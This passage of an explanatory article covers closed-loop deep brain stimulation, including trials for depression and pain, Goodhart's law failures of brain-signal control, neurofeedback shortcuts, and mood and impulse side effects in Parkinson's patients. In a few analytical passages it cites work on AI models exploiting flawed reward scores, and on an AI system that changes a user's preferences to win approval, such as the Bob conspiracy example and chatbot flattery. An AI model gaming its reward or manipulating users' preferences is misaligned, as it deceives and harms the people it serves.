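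Gamma fell only in the two trials that brought improvement, but with just five trials, this could easily happen by chance. Two falls placed at random among the five would coincide with the two improvements one time in ten. The three trials without improvement also differed in other ways: the team had used a different pattern of stimulation, or the patient had few symptoms to relieve, or the stimulation mainly affected her energy.

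Even a hundred such trials would be consistent with more than one explanation. Stimulation might lower gamma and thereby lift mood, it might lift mood by some other route and gamma might fall as a result, or it might do both separately. Scangos and colleagues write only that lowering gamma "may be a requirement" for improvement. If the second or third explanation is right, gamma could still be useful for timing stimulation, even though lowering it would not be what improves mood.

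### Why the open-loop trials failed

The case for closed-loop treatment of depression rests partly on the failure of open-loop treatment. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, an undated set of slides by Krystal, Chang and colleagues at UCSF, summarizes the two largest randomized trials. In one, 29 patients received real or sham stimulation of the VC/VS, where stimulation later helped the UCSF patient. The response rate was 20% with real stimulation and 14% with sham. The other trial, with 90 patients, targeted the subcallosal cingulate, a region below the front of the corpus callosum that earlier open-label work had linked to recovery. The response rate was 20% with real stimulation and 17% with sham, and the investigators stopped the trial at its midpoint because it was unlikely to show a benefit.

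Krystal and colleagues blame the design of the treatment. Every patient in a trial received stimulation at one site, around the clock, although symptoms differ between patients and come and go in each of them. They point out that nobody knows whether stimulation during sleep or symptom-free hours helps or harms.

There is some evidence that stimulating people who are not depressed might do harm. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) summarizes preliminary results from Michael Fox's group on electrodes connected to a brain circuit associated with depression. Stimulation was associated with improvement in people who were severely depressed beforehand, but with the onset of depression in people who were not depressed. These results compare different patients, and the pattern may not hold as one patient's mood changes from hour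 to hour. If it does, the timing of stimulation would matter.

The earlier trials may instead have failed because the electrodes were poorly placed. Fleeting and colleagues also report that surgeons who target the subcallosal cingulate now use scans of each patient's nerve fibres, and that this has raised long-term response rates from about 50% to about 80%. The stimulation is still open-loop, so if better targeting is enough, treating depression may not require a controller. However, those rates do not come from a comparison with sham stimulation, and open-label results also looked good before the failed trials. A multicentre trial of the more precise method is under way.

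### A signal of recovery

Researchers have also looked in the subcallosal cingulate for a signal that changes over weeks instead of minutes. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists beta power there among the markers that earlier studies of DBS for depression used to track symptoms, response and remission. One way to find such a signal is to train a classifier to tell recordings made during the weeks when a patient is ill from those made after recovery.

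A disagreement between the brain signal and a patient's ratings does not necessarily mean the signal is wrong. If the signal shifted back towards the ill pattern while the ratings were still good, and the patient relapsed some weeks later, the signal would have been the better guide.

Such a signal is of little use for deciding whether to stimulate in the next six seconds, but it can help a clinician decide whether a bad week calls for a change in settings or will pass. Tissue heals around an electrode and the brain adapts to months of current, so early and late weeks differ in more than depression. A classifier could learn to recognize those changes instead of recovery. The UCSF patient's amygdala signal was less prone to this problem.

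### A signal for anxiety but not for mood

In Wang and colleagues' study, the brain signal and the ratings did not match. They treated 26 people with treatment-resistant depression at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, all with open-loop stimulation. The electrodes reached the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), a small structure involved in fear and anxiety, and the neighbouring nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system.

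The study had two phases, which support different conclusions. The first was open-label and lasted at least six months. Clinicians adjusted each patient's settings about every two weeks as needed. By the last assessment, 13 of the 26 patients had responded, and 9 of those were in remission. These results are encouraging for such a group, but everyone knew the stimulation was on.

The second phase was a double-blind crossover, with two weeks of real stimulation and two of sham. Wang and colleagues leave its clinical results to a separate paper, so the 50% response rate comes only from the open-label phase. They do report that real stimulation lowered theta power, the strength of a slow brain rhythm, in the BNST of nine patients compared with sham. This blinded comparison shows that stimulation caused the change in the signal, and the UCSF case offers no evidence as strong.

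Across the crossover, theta correlated with clinicians' depression scores (*r* = 0.42). It was less closely related to patients' own ratings of mood and anxiety, made at the time of 110 recordings. Theta rose with anxiety, with a correlation of 0.24, but had no significant relation to mood. The squared correlation for anxiety was about 0.06, compared with 0.52 in the UCSF patient. This comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues pooled nine people and used the same signal for all of them, while the UCSF team searched for the best signal in one patient.

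One likely reason for the seemingly contradictory correlation with clinicians' scores is that the Hamilton scale includes anxiety items. Another is that the data combine weeks of real and sham treatment, so stimulation could have lowered theta and depression scores by separate routes.

Wang and colleagues suggest theta as a possible signal for closed-loop treatment. Based on their figures, such a device would respond somewhat to anxiety but hardly at all to low mood, so a patient who felt low but not anxious might get no stimulation.

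Theta could also be used as a forecast. In 17 patients, lower theta around the time of surgery predicted greater improvement in depression three months later, with an *R*² of 0.55. But it was unrelated to how depressed they were at the time. A signal can predict recovery without measuring current mood, so the 0.55 is not evidence that theta measures mood. Theta also did not predict relief from anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* links that relief to better quality of life at six months.

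### The closed-loop pain trial

Chronic pain presents the same problem as depression, because only the patient can report it. UCSF researchers have taken the two-stage method furthest for pain in *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, a trial they posted as a preprint in August 2025. Six people with nerve pain that no treatment had relieved spent ten days in hospital with temporary electrodes. Five had meaningful relief and received permanent implants. The team used machine learning to find each person's pain signal in recordings made at home, and programmed the implants to respond to that signal and to the sleep-wake cycle.

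Saal, Khambhati and colleagues, in *Decoding Chronic Pain States from Distributed Intracranial Recordings*, show roughly how well such states can be read from brain signals. They distinguished high pain from low in multi-day recordings from six people, with a median AUC of 0.72 and better-than-chance results in five of the six. The two-stage method also assumes that a permanent electrode will pick up the signal that a temporary one found. According to *Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation*, whether it does depends on how closely the permanent electrode's position matches the temporary one's.

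After an open-label period, the pain patients entered a double-blind crossover between closed-loop and sham stimulation. Closed-loop stimulation worked better than sham, and some patients' relief has lasted up to three and a half years. Oman Observer's *Treating chronic pain is hard. An experimental approach shows promise* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, gives a reduction of about 60% in average daily pain. Lindell's *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain* gives a 50% reduction in pain intensity. It also reports daily step counts, which do not depend on self-report and rose 18% after real stimulation and 1% after sham.

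The pain trial offers better evidence than the depression case because it included a blinded sham period and more than one patient. But it compared closed-loop stimulation only with sham, although the investigators had originally planned, according to UCSF, to test it against "traditional open-loop DBS or sham". Without an open-loop arm, the trial cannot show whether the pain signals contributed anything. Prasad Shirvalkar, one of the investigators, told the Times that the trial showed personalized stimulation can work, "but it's not proof that it's necessary".

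The question matters in practice because the signals are hard to find. For one patient, Ed Mowery, it took about a year to get his biomarkers to trigger the stimulator reliably. He can also choose a fixed pattern of stimulation, and finds that the responsive setting usually works best. His judgement is some evidence for the responsive setting, but he knows which setting he is using, which could bias him.

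### PReSiDio's three arms

PReSiDio includes the comparison that the pain trial lacks. Lampert, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, describe its three stages. The first two are those the UCSF patient went through, ten days of mapping and then a permanent implant with a period of tuning. The third is a blinded crossover in which each patient receives, in random order:

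- stimulation that the biomarker triggers
- fixed intermittent stimulation, which comes in bursts regardless of the biomarker
- sham stimulation

Let *B*, *F* and *S* be a patient's average depression scores in these three conditions, with lower scores better. The total benefit of closed-loop treatment over sham then splits into two parts:

*S* − *B* = (*S* − *F*) + (*F* − *B*)

The first part, *S* − *F*, is the benefit of bursts of current regardless of their timing. The second, *F* − *B*, is the added benefit of having the device respond to the biomarker. Suppose that *S* is 30 and *B* is 12. A trial with only a sham comparison would measure a benefit of 18 points, but separating the two parts requires the middle arm, which measures *F*. If *F* is 14, the current accounts for 16 of the 18 points and the biomarker adds 2. If *F* is 28, the current accounts for only 2 points and the other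 16 depend on timing.

For a fair comparison, the fixed schedule must deliver about as many bursts as the biomarker would have triggered. Otherwise *F* − *B* would mix the effect of timing with the effect of dose. For the UCSF patient, who used up her 300 bursts on four days out of five, a matched timer would have changed little except the times of day she received them.

Lampert and colleagues call the middle arm fixed intermittent stimulation, while ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes it as stimulation "triggered by sham biomarker". A sham biomarker could produce bursts as irregular as the real one's, which a timer would not. That would make it the stricter control, since it would rule out the explanation that irregular stimulation works better because the brain adapts to it less. In either version, the patient's signal does not control what the device does.

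The periods last six weeks, and each patient repeats the sequence after six months of treatment. Repetition helps because depression changes slowly and the benefit of one period may carry over into the next. A patient who stays well through six weeks of sham might have had a placebo response, or might still be benefiting from earlier stimulation.

The same group has designed a second trial for people with bipolar II disorder, in which depression alternates with hypomania. UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression* doubles the periods to 12 weeks, uses fixed intermittent stimulation as the active control, and varies the starting date so that neither patients nor raters can guess when the conditions change. Participants must keep taking medication against mania, and people who have had a manic or hypomanic episode in the past two years cannot join.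 The group expects to enroll ten participants.

PReSiDio plans to enroll twelve participants. It has moved slowly since it opened in July 2019, which is unsurprising given that each participant undergoes two brain operations and more than a year of testing. Krystal and colleagues' slides list six participants. A registry copy updated in August 2026, *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression* (2019), shows that the trial is still recruiting and gives June 2030 as the estimated completion date for its main measurements.

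## Why a controlled signal can drift from a person's welfare

In the UCSF patient, the number of detections explained 59% of the variation in self-rated depression. This correlation doesn't show what happens to the symptom, or to the rest of the person's life, once a device starts to change the signal. The signal can drift from the person's welfare in at least six ways, most of which are forms of Goodhart's law.

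Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who wants to achieve a goal *G*, knows too little about it to act on it directly, and acts on a metric *M* instead. In a stimulator the controller is the regulator, *M* is the signal *y*, and *G* is relief from a symptom or, more broadly, the person's welfare *W*. Pressure on *M* can break its link with *G* in four ways:

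- Regressional: *M* is *G* plus noise, so high values of *M* tend to contain a lot of noise.
- Extremal: extreme values of *M* occur in conditions unlike those in which people observed the link, and the link does not hold there.
- Causal: the regulator's own action changes *M* without changing *G* to match.
- Adversarial: someone else responds to the regulator's use of *M* in a way that spoils it.

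Regressional and extremal failures can happen even when the regulator only selects, as an employer does when hiring by test score, but a causal failure requires the regulator to intervene. A stimulator selects and intervenes, because its threshold determines when to treat and its current then acts on the brain.

### The signal has other causes

A toy example shows how much of a detection can come from something other than the symptom. Suppose that

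*y* = *S* + *N*

where *S* is the severity of the symptom and *N* is unrelated arousal, such as excitement at a football match. Both follow bell curves with a mean of zero and vary independently of each other. Let *S* have a variance of 0.59 and *N* a variance of 0.41. The variance of *y* is then 1, and the symptom accounts for 59% of it, as in the UCSF patient. (What made up the rest in her case is unknown.)

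Now take a reading of *y* = 2, a level that only about 2% of readings exceed. On average, each part contributes to the reading in proportion to its variance:

expected *S* = 0.59 × 2 = 1.18

expected *N* = 0.41 × 2 = 0.82

On average, therefore, about two-fifths of the reading that triggers the device comes from something other than the symptom. Individual readings vary, and in more than a third of those at this level, arousal contributes more than the symptom does.

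This is the regressional form, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless calls it the easiest form to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Someone who knows the two variances can estimate from a reading of 2 that the symptom is at about 1.18.

The correction affects how strongly a device should respond. Suppose that stimulation changes only *S*, and that zero is the best value of *S*, so both too much and too little treatment do harm. One controller cancels every reading in full. At *y* = 2 it lowers *S* by 2, which leaves *S* at −0.82 on average, so the patient tends to be overtreated even though the signal is exactly on target. Across all readings, this controller cuts the variance of *S* from 0.59 to 0.41. A gentler controller that cancels only 59% of each reading leaves the signal off target but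 cuts the variance of *S* to 0.24, which is better for the patient.

The bell curves in this example are favorable to the device because they make very large errors extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the harm depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful, and they show that long tails make harm more likely. In the toy example, a reading of 10 would imply a symptom of 5.9. On a real electrode, that reading would more likely come from a heartbeat or a sudden movement, so a controller that responded most strongly to its largest readings would mainly be treating interference.

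### The signal changes and the symptom does not

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal form with a teacher who alters test scores. The scores rise, but the pupils have learned nothing more, so the scores no longer measure learning. In the toy example, a current that acted on *N* alone could bring *y* from 2 to 0 while *S* stayed at 1.18, and the controller would record the same success as if the symptom had gone.

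The UCSF patient's five stimulation trials don't rule out the possibility that stimulation affected her gamma activity and her mood by separate routes. If it did, a search for the settings that lower gamma most could easily end at settings that do little for her mood.

A device can also improve the symptom its signal represents while worsening another. He, Mostofi and colleagues (2020), in *Subthalamic beta-targeted neurofeedback speeds up movement initiation but increases tremor*, found this in Parkinson's disease using neurofeedback instead of electrical stimulation. Neurofeedback shows people a measure of their own brain activity so that they can learn to change it. Twelve patients, off medication, watched an on-screen basketball that dropped whenever beta power in the subthalamic nucleus crossed a threshold. They tried to keep the ball up, for instance by imagining a hand movement, and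 within a day they could lower their beta activity. Their reaction time in a pinching task that followed fell from 511 to 487 milliseconds, but the training also increased tremor.

Five of the twelve had tremor during the experiment. He and colleagues tested nine brain hemispheres in these five, and for seven of them, tremor in the opposite hand was worse during training than when the patient just watched the ball. Tremor did not differ between training and watching in trials with similar beta power, which suggests that the fall in beta mattered and that the effort of training was not the whole explanation. They also cite an earlier finding that tremor returned in one patient in five when stimulators delivered current only during high beta.

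AI researchers face the same difficulty when they reduce many aims to one score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI models exploit flawed reward scores, calls this "objective compression". A compressed score gives the same value to outcomes that differ in ways people care about. A low beta reading is compressed in this way, since a patient who moves freely and one whose hand shakes can both have it.

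### Control goes beyond the range that anyone checked

Wind speed rises regularly with height, but only up to the top of the atmosphere's boundary layer. Manheim and Garrabrant use this example to illustrate a change of regime, one version of the extremal form. Someone who correctly learned the rule near the ground would still predict wind speed wrongly above that layer. In another version, the rule was only ever an approximation, and its errors were too small to notice in the range where people first tested it.

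Researchers calibrate a brain signal over a limited range of conditions, and it may be less reliable outside them. The UCSF team first matched gamma to mood in recordings made without recent stimulation, but a controller may then deliver hundreds of bursts a day for months to keep a signal low. Beta became a weaker guide in the four Parkinson's patients whose stimulators ran all day at home.

A regressional error grows in proportion to the reading, so engineers can estimate it from calibration data. *Embedded Agency* points out that an extremal failure is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up. Good results under gentle control are therefore only limited evidence about strong control.

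### The link changes over time

The link between signal and symptom can also weaken while the controller's rule stays the same, for instance because the disease progresses or the brain adapts to stimulation. This drift is a causal failure if the stimulation itself altered the link, but closer to a change of regime if the illness moved into a new phase.

In the toy example, a device might fail this way. Suppose it fires when *y* exceeds 2, and the person is in a severe spell with *S* = 2. Half of the readings will cross the threshold, since *N* is above zero half the time. If the signal's response to the symptom later halves, so that *y* = 0.5*S* + *N*, only about 6% of readings will cross it during an equally severe spell, and the person would receive far less stimulation. The log would show a quieter signal and fewer detections, just as it would after a recovery.

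### The person learns a shortcut

The adversarial form includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a story from colonial India. The British authorities are supposed to have paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The reward gave them a reason to raise the number of dead cobras, and breeding was easier than hunting. They meant the authorities no particular harm.

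Users of biofeedback devices are in a somewhat similar position, although they both take the shortcut and are misled by it. These devices measure a bodily signal and reward the user for changing it with a sound or a score, which is the action *u*, so the loop depends on the user's own learning. The UCSF patient, by contrast, could not feel her stimulation and had no feedback to learn from.

Bose (2026), in *Why Meditation Wearables Fail*, argues that every current device of this kind has the same flaw. The Muse headband records an electroencephalogram (EEG, the brain's electrical activity at the scalp) and plays soothing sounds when its software classifies the recording as calm. HeartMath's sensor scores the regularity of the user's heart rhythm, and a game on the Unyte IOM2 advances when the user breathes slowly. Let *R* be the measure that the device rewards, *V* the benefit it is supposed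 to bring, and *π* a policy, here a way of responding to the feedback. Bose's claim is that

arg max_*π* E_*π*[*R*] ≉ arg max_*π* E_*π*[*V*]

On the left is the policy with the highest expected score, and on the right the policy with the highest expected benefit. The symbol between them means "is not approximately equal to". Bose expects the user's brain to settle on the policy that earns the highest score, with three possible failures:

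- Proxy mismatch: the signal does not correspond to the benefit. An EEG that Muse counts as calm can come from drowsiness or mild dissociation (a sense of detachment) as well as from meditation.
- Strategy shortcutting: the user finds an easier way to produce the signal, such as a certain jaw position or simply breathing six times a minute.
- Transfer failure: the user is calm with the device on and unchanged with it off.

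Bose worries most about the shortcut of emotional suppression. In Bose's account, someone who suppresses an emotion sweats less and has a quieter EEG than someone who feels it fully, so the device rewards suppression as reliably as equanimity. The user hears the soothing sounds and believes the training is working. Bose cites research on intensive meditators who thought they were developing equanimity but were suppressing their emotions, with bad effects over time. The idea is plausible, but Bose does not test whether users of wearables do the same. Suppression may also not always earn a good score, because the effort of holding back an emotion can raise arousal.

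Bose also concludes more from the formula than it supports. Two different policies can bring nearly the same benefit, so the inequality alone does not show that the user loses anything. Heart-rate biofeedback also rewards a proxy, yet Bose reports that it has moderate effects on stress and anxiety.

### What the neurofeedback trials found

Bose relies partly on *Mindfulness-based neurofeedback* (Treves, Greene and colleagues, 2024), a review of 18 reports of laboratory studies on 419 people who meditated while receiving feedback from an EEG or a brain scanner. According to Bose, signals changed fairly consistently during sessions, but lasting benefits were uncertain and many studies lacked a proper sham condition.

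The review supports the second and third of these claims, but its evidence on the signals is more mixed. In the scanner studies, activity usually fell in the default-mode network, a set of brain regions active when the mind wanders, but meditating without feedback might lower it too. The only scanner study with both sham feedback and a large sample (60 people) found no significant effect of real feedback on its target. In another study, 15 people could still lower this activity two months later, but the earlier gains in their behaviour had disappeared. This pattern is consistent with drift, although the follow-up had no control group.

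*Consumer-Grade Neurofeedback With Mindfulness Meditation* (Treves, Bajwa and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials of consumer devices, including 16 randomized controlled trials, 11 of which used the Muse headband. Distress fell slightly more in users than in control groups, most of which used a meditation app. The difference was 0.29 standard deviations, or 0.16 after the strictest correction for results that the original studies left out. Mindfulness did not improve. The three randomized trials that reported the brain signal showed no effect on it, but they were too small to rule out a modest one.

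These results complicate Bose's account. A user who takes a shortcut has to learn to raise the score, and there is no good evidence that headband users learn to raise it by any means. In the trials, people felt a little better while the signal stayed the same, which is closer to the reverse of drift. The consumer meta-analysis suggests that this improvement is a placebo effect of brain technology, which it calls "neurosuggestion". None of its trials used sham neurofeedback, so they cannot test that explanation.

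Studies of functional MRI neurofeedback provide better evidence for shortcuts. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen, which depends partly on breathing, so participants can change the signal by breathing differently. *Physiological artefact control in real-time fMRI neurofeedback* (Zhang, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 227 studies and found that only 31% reported any attempt to deal with the effects of breathing or heartbeat during the training itself. In one of the team's earlier studies, a significant difference between groups disappeared once they corrected for such effects.

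But breathing cannot easily explain the whole literature. Among studies that trained activity in a brain region, the average effect was 0.73 standard deviations in those with correction and 0.68 in those without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people in the uncorrected studies may have learned to regulate their breathing or heart rate about as well as people in the corrected studies learned to regulate their brains. The averages are consistent with this but do not show that it happened. Breathing is also closely tied to arousal, which people want to change in some training, so it is not always an error.

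### The intervention changes what the person wants

Manheim and Garrabrant treat the regulator's goal as fixed in all four of their forms of Goodhart's law. A device that affects mood may change the goal too, because a person's mood affects what they want and how they judge their life. Someone with hypomania brought on by stimulation may sincerely approve of the setting that caused it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write *θ* for a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, *R_θ*, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times.

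In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state he scores this at −100. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will get, over three steps,

−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

For any period longer than two steps, the best policy by this measure is to convert Bob and keep showing him conspiracy theories. The system measures his approval correctly at every step, and he does approve from the second step onward, but the system itself produced that approval.

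Using only the person's initial preferences avoids Bob's problem if he starts in his natural state, but it causes other problems. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet and will hate it once he is one. A system that serves his initial preference will make him a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he becomes. A therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences may similarly encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that they endorsed when they started.

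A system could instead consider only the immediate future. That would protect Bob, since the benefit of converting him takes three steps to appear, but it would not prevent clickbait, which brings an immediate benefit and reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is the only acceptable policy in many settings. Their strictest objective allows a system to act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system under every set of preferences they might come to hold, a condition that only inaction meets in Bob's case.

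Carroll and colleagues mention education and therapy as cases where people seek influence, and they do not conclude that influence is bad. Depression treatment is another such case. A patient who recovers will probably want things that seemed pointless before, and it would be odd to judge the treatment by the preferences they had while depressed. A change in preferences is therefore not in itself a drift from welfare, but it makes the person's later approval weak evidence that the change was good.

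The risk depends on what the system optimizes. A controller that tracks amygdala gamma does not optimize the patient's approval, although approval can still influence the clinician who chooses the target. An AI companion trained on user ratings optimizes approval directly, and Carroll and colleagues think chatbot flattery may arise this way.

### When the system itself keeps adapting

Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposes the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for a related failure. The paper is mainly about brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into text or movement with growing help from AI, but it extends the idea to closed-loop stimulation. Neuroadaptive overfitting occurs when short-term measures improve while durable goals get worse as the system adapts its assistance, *a*:

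Δ*P*(*a*) > 0 while Δ*G*(*a*) < 0

Here *P* is a short-term measure of performance, and *G* is a goal of the user or clinician that researchers specified in advance. In a speech interface, *P* might be words per minute, and *G* might be whether the words are the ones the person meant. In a stimulator, *P* might be immediate relief, and *G* might be safety or lasting relief.

Nagarajan limits the term to systems whose policy, or effective behaviour, changes over repeated use in response to the user's signals or reactions. A fixed policy that helps too much is "over-assistance". This definition would mostly exclude a stimulator with a fixed threshold, even if its patient slowly got worse, but could include a companion that adjusts its style after every conversation. Drift is also broader than the term because the gap between the short-term measure and the durable goal grows even when the measure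 improves and the goal stays where it was.

The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers feed identical brain recordings to several assistance policies, so that any difference in outcome must come from the policy and not from errors in reading the brain. They could then reduce the assistance and see what the user can still do.

Bose's and Nagarajan's papers are conceptual and report no new trials. They describe how drift could happen and how to look for it, but they don't estimate how common it is.

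### What keeps drift small

Drift is not inevitable. Even in the toy example, a reading of 2 is good evidence of a worse symptom than usual, and both controllers leave the person better off than no treatment would. In some experiments, researchers have also changed a signal and found the benefit they hoped for.

In *Deep brain electrical neurofeedback allows Parkinson patients to control pathological oscillations*, patients learned to lower their beta power through their DBS electrodes, and their movement was still better two days later. A review, *Opportunities and challenges for deep brain stimulation electrode-guided neurofeedback for symptom mitigation*, describes a first study in which hand movements became about 9% more frequent immediately after training. The review compares this result with the increase in tremor that He and colleagues found, so the same signal can be a good proxy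 for one symptom and a bad one for another.

A signal can remain useful even when subjects control it with different strategies. In *Beta band oscillations in motor cortex reflect neural population signals*, monkeys learned to raise and lower beta power, and their other brain rhythms suggest that they did so in different ways. High and low beta were still consistently related to when the animals began to move. A shortcut does little harm if every way of changing the signal also produces the result people care about.

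The table sets out a condition that limits each kind of drift.

| How drift arises | Form of Goodhart's law | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The signal has other causes | Regressional | A response scaled to how much of the signal the symptom explains, and few very large errors |
| The signal changes without the symptom | Causal | A signal that lies on the route by which the treatment works |
| Control goes beyond the checked range | Extremal | Limits on the action, and a target at which the system stops |
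| The link changes over time | Causal or extremal | Fresh comparisons with the symptom, made more often than the link changes |
| The person learns a shortcut | Adversarial | No reward for the signal itself, or a signal that is hard to produce without the benefit |
| The person's preferences change | None of the four | Judgements from before the change as well as after it |

Most of these conditions require someone to measure the outcome separately from the signal. Bose proposes such a test for wearables, in which users meditate without the device and the training counts as a success only if they notice distraction sooner than they did at the start. Stimulators are harder to test this way because many patients need stimulation to stay well and aren't expected to learn to do without it. For them, the separate measure has to be symptoms and daily life while the device is running.

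The optimizer's power also matters. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that Goodhart effects become more important as more power goes into optimizing the proxy, and Wang and colleagues make the same point about AI models, which search for high scores where the score is least reliable. An adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease is a relatively weak optimizer. It adjusts only the current, between two limits that a clinician has tested on the patient. An AI companion chooses among an enormous number of replies, and nobody can test them all on the user first.

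## How stimulation changes behaviour beyond its target

Adjusting the strength or position of a current to steady a person's hand can also change how they behave. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose hand tremor had worsened. He had no psychiatric history, although a higher dose of medication had once caused hallucinations and hypersexuality. His clinicians raised the voltage on the right side of his brain. On the left, they switched on an extra contact, one of the four metal surfaces on each lead, lower in the subthalamic nucleus. Fifteen minutes later the man, normally calm and quiet, was clapping, kicking and laughing uncontrollably. Reducing the current helped in the clinic, but after he went home he was still impulsive and grabbed a waitress in a restaurant.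 He described "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do".

Two weeks later the team tested the settings again on video, six hours after his morning medication. He rated his mood on a scale where higher scores are worse, scoring 51 on his usual settings and 43 after the team increased stimulation on the right. When the team added the lower left contact at 2.5 volts, his score dropped to −4, a 55-point improvement over his usual settings, but he also squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner by the leg. Back on his usual settings, he scored 46. His mood improved and worsened with the stimulation within one session, which makes a drug effect unlikely.

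His stimulator was open-loop. So were the others in the cases below, except for a few that patients controlled themselves.

### Why current meant for movement reaches mood

The subthalamic nucleus is small and serves more than movement. Pomes, D'Urso and colleagues (2025), in *Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, divide it into an upper, outer motor region, an associative region for thinking, and a lower, inner limbic region for emotion and motivation. Surgeons aim for the motor region, but current from even a well-placed electrode can spread into the other two. The nucleus normally helps hold back actions and impulses, so stimulation that makes movement easier may also weaken impulse control.

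In the man with tremor, both leads were well placed, and a computer model showed current spreading into the limbic region on the left. But it showed a similar spread on the right, where stimulation hardly affected his mood, so anatomy alone doesn't explain his reaction.

The dose of stimulation also affects behaviour. Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine supply to some circuits sooner than to others, so a current that restores a badly damaged movement circuit may overdrive a healthier one nearby. *Caregiver Burden in Partners of Parkinsonian Patients with Deep Brain Stimulation* notes that each region has its own dose-response curve, but that clinicians adjust treatment mainly to control movement.

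Moving the stimulation a few millimetres can also reverse its effect. Piasecki and Jefferson (2004), in *Psychiatric Complications of Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease*, retell the case of a 65-year-old woman with no psychiatric history. One of her electrode contacts lay in the substantia nigra, just below the subthalamic nucleus. Within seconds of her doctors switching it on, she became profoundly sad and suicidal. The feeling lifted less than 90 seconds after they stopped and came back each time they tried that contact again. Stimulation through her other contacts improved her movement without changing her mood.

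### How often mood rises

Estimates of how often stimulation raises mood depend on what doctors count and how hard they look. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease*, a review of 82 patients' charts, reports raised mood from stimulation in 9 (11%), though such episodes rarely meet the full criteria for mania or hypomania. *Limbic Stimulation Drives Mania in STN-DBS in Parkinson Disease* reports that 18 of 111 consecutive patients (16%), 17 of them men, developed mania during a year of follow-up. In 15 of the 18, the current was reaching the limbic region, and the mania resolved after clinicians moved the stimulation to the motor region. Clinicians also reduced dopamine drugs, and some patients took an antipsychotic, so moving the stimulation may not fully explain the recovery.

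Doctors find still more cases when they test each contact deliberately. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation*, looked back at 70 patients who had been tested this way at up to 3.5 volts. At least 22 became hypomanic within a minute of the current reaching a certain level. Many only smiled or burst out laughing, but one invited the doctors to a meal and displayed his collection of ancient coins, and another became violent. Because these were brief reactions to test settings, they show how many patients are susceptible but not how many are still hypomanic when they go home.

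### Current or medication

Dopamine drugs can themselves cause compulsive gambling, spending, eating or sexual behaviour, which doctors call impulse-control disorders. Dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine in the brain, are particularly likely to cause them. After a successful operation, doctors usually reduce these drugs, so medication and stimulation change at the same time.

Impulse control improves on average after subthalamic stimulation. Santin, Voulleminot and colleagues followed 217 patients in *Impact of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Impulse Control Disorders*. Before surgery, 10.6% had an impulse-control disorder. A year later, nearly all of those patients had improved, while 3.6% of all patients had developed a new disorder. The improvement came mainly from cutting the average dose of dopamine agonists from 310 to 109 milligrams a day. Neither the power nor the position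 of the stimulation made a detectable difference, but most of the active contacts were in the motor region, so the study provides little evidence about current that spreads beyond that region.

Some patients got worse, which the average does not show. *Impulse Control Disorders Following Bilateral Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Stiep, Ramirez-Zamora and colleagues, 2021) compared questionnaires from 160 patients before surgery and a year afterwards. Scores improved by more than five points out of 64 in 20% of patients and worsened by more than five in about 12%.

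The best comparison comes from a randomized trial, EARLYSTIM, in which 124 patients received stimulation plus medication and 127 received medication alone. Lhommée, Wojtecki and colleagues report in *Behavioural outcomes of subthalamic stimulation and medical therapy versus medical therapy alone* that after two years the stimulation group had cut its dopamine medication by 39%, while the medication-only group had increased its by 21%. Behaviours typical of too much dopamine, such as impulsiveness, had decreased with stimulation and increased without it. The trial was open-label, and because it compared two packages of treatment, it cannot separate the effects of the current from those of the lower dose. It does show that patients who decline surgery can still have behavioural problems.

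Apathy, a loss of motivation and interest, is the opposite problem, and its cause is less clear. *Motivational and cognitive predictors of apathy after subthalamic nucleus stimulation* covers 367 patients. The number with apathy rose from 49 before surgery to 94 (26%) a year later. Of those 94, 67 were newly apathetic, while 22 other patients were no longer apathetic. Pomes and colleagues cite a cohort in which apathy rose from 3% to 25% over an average of six years.

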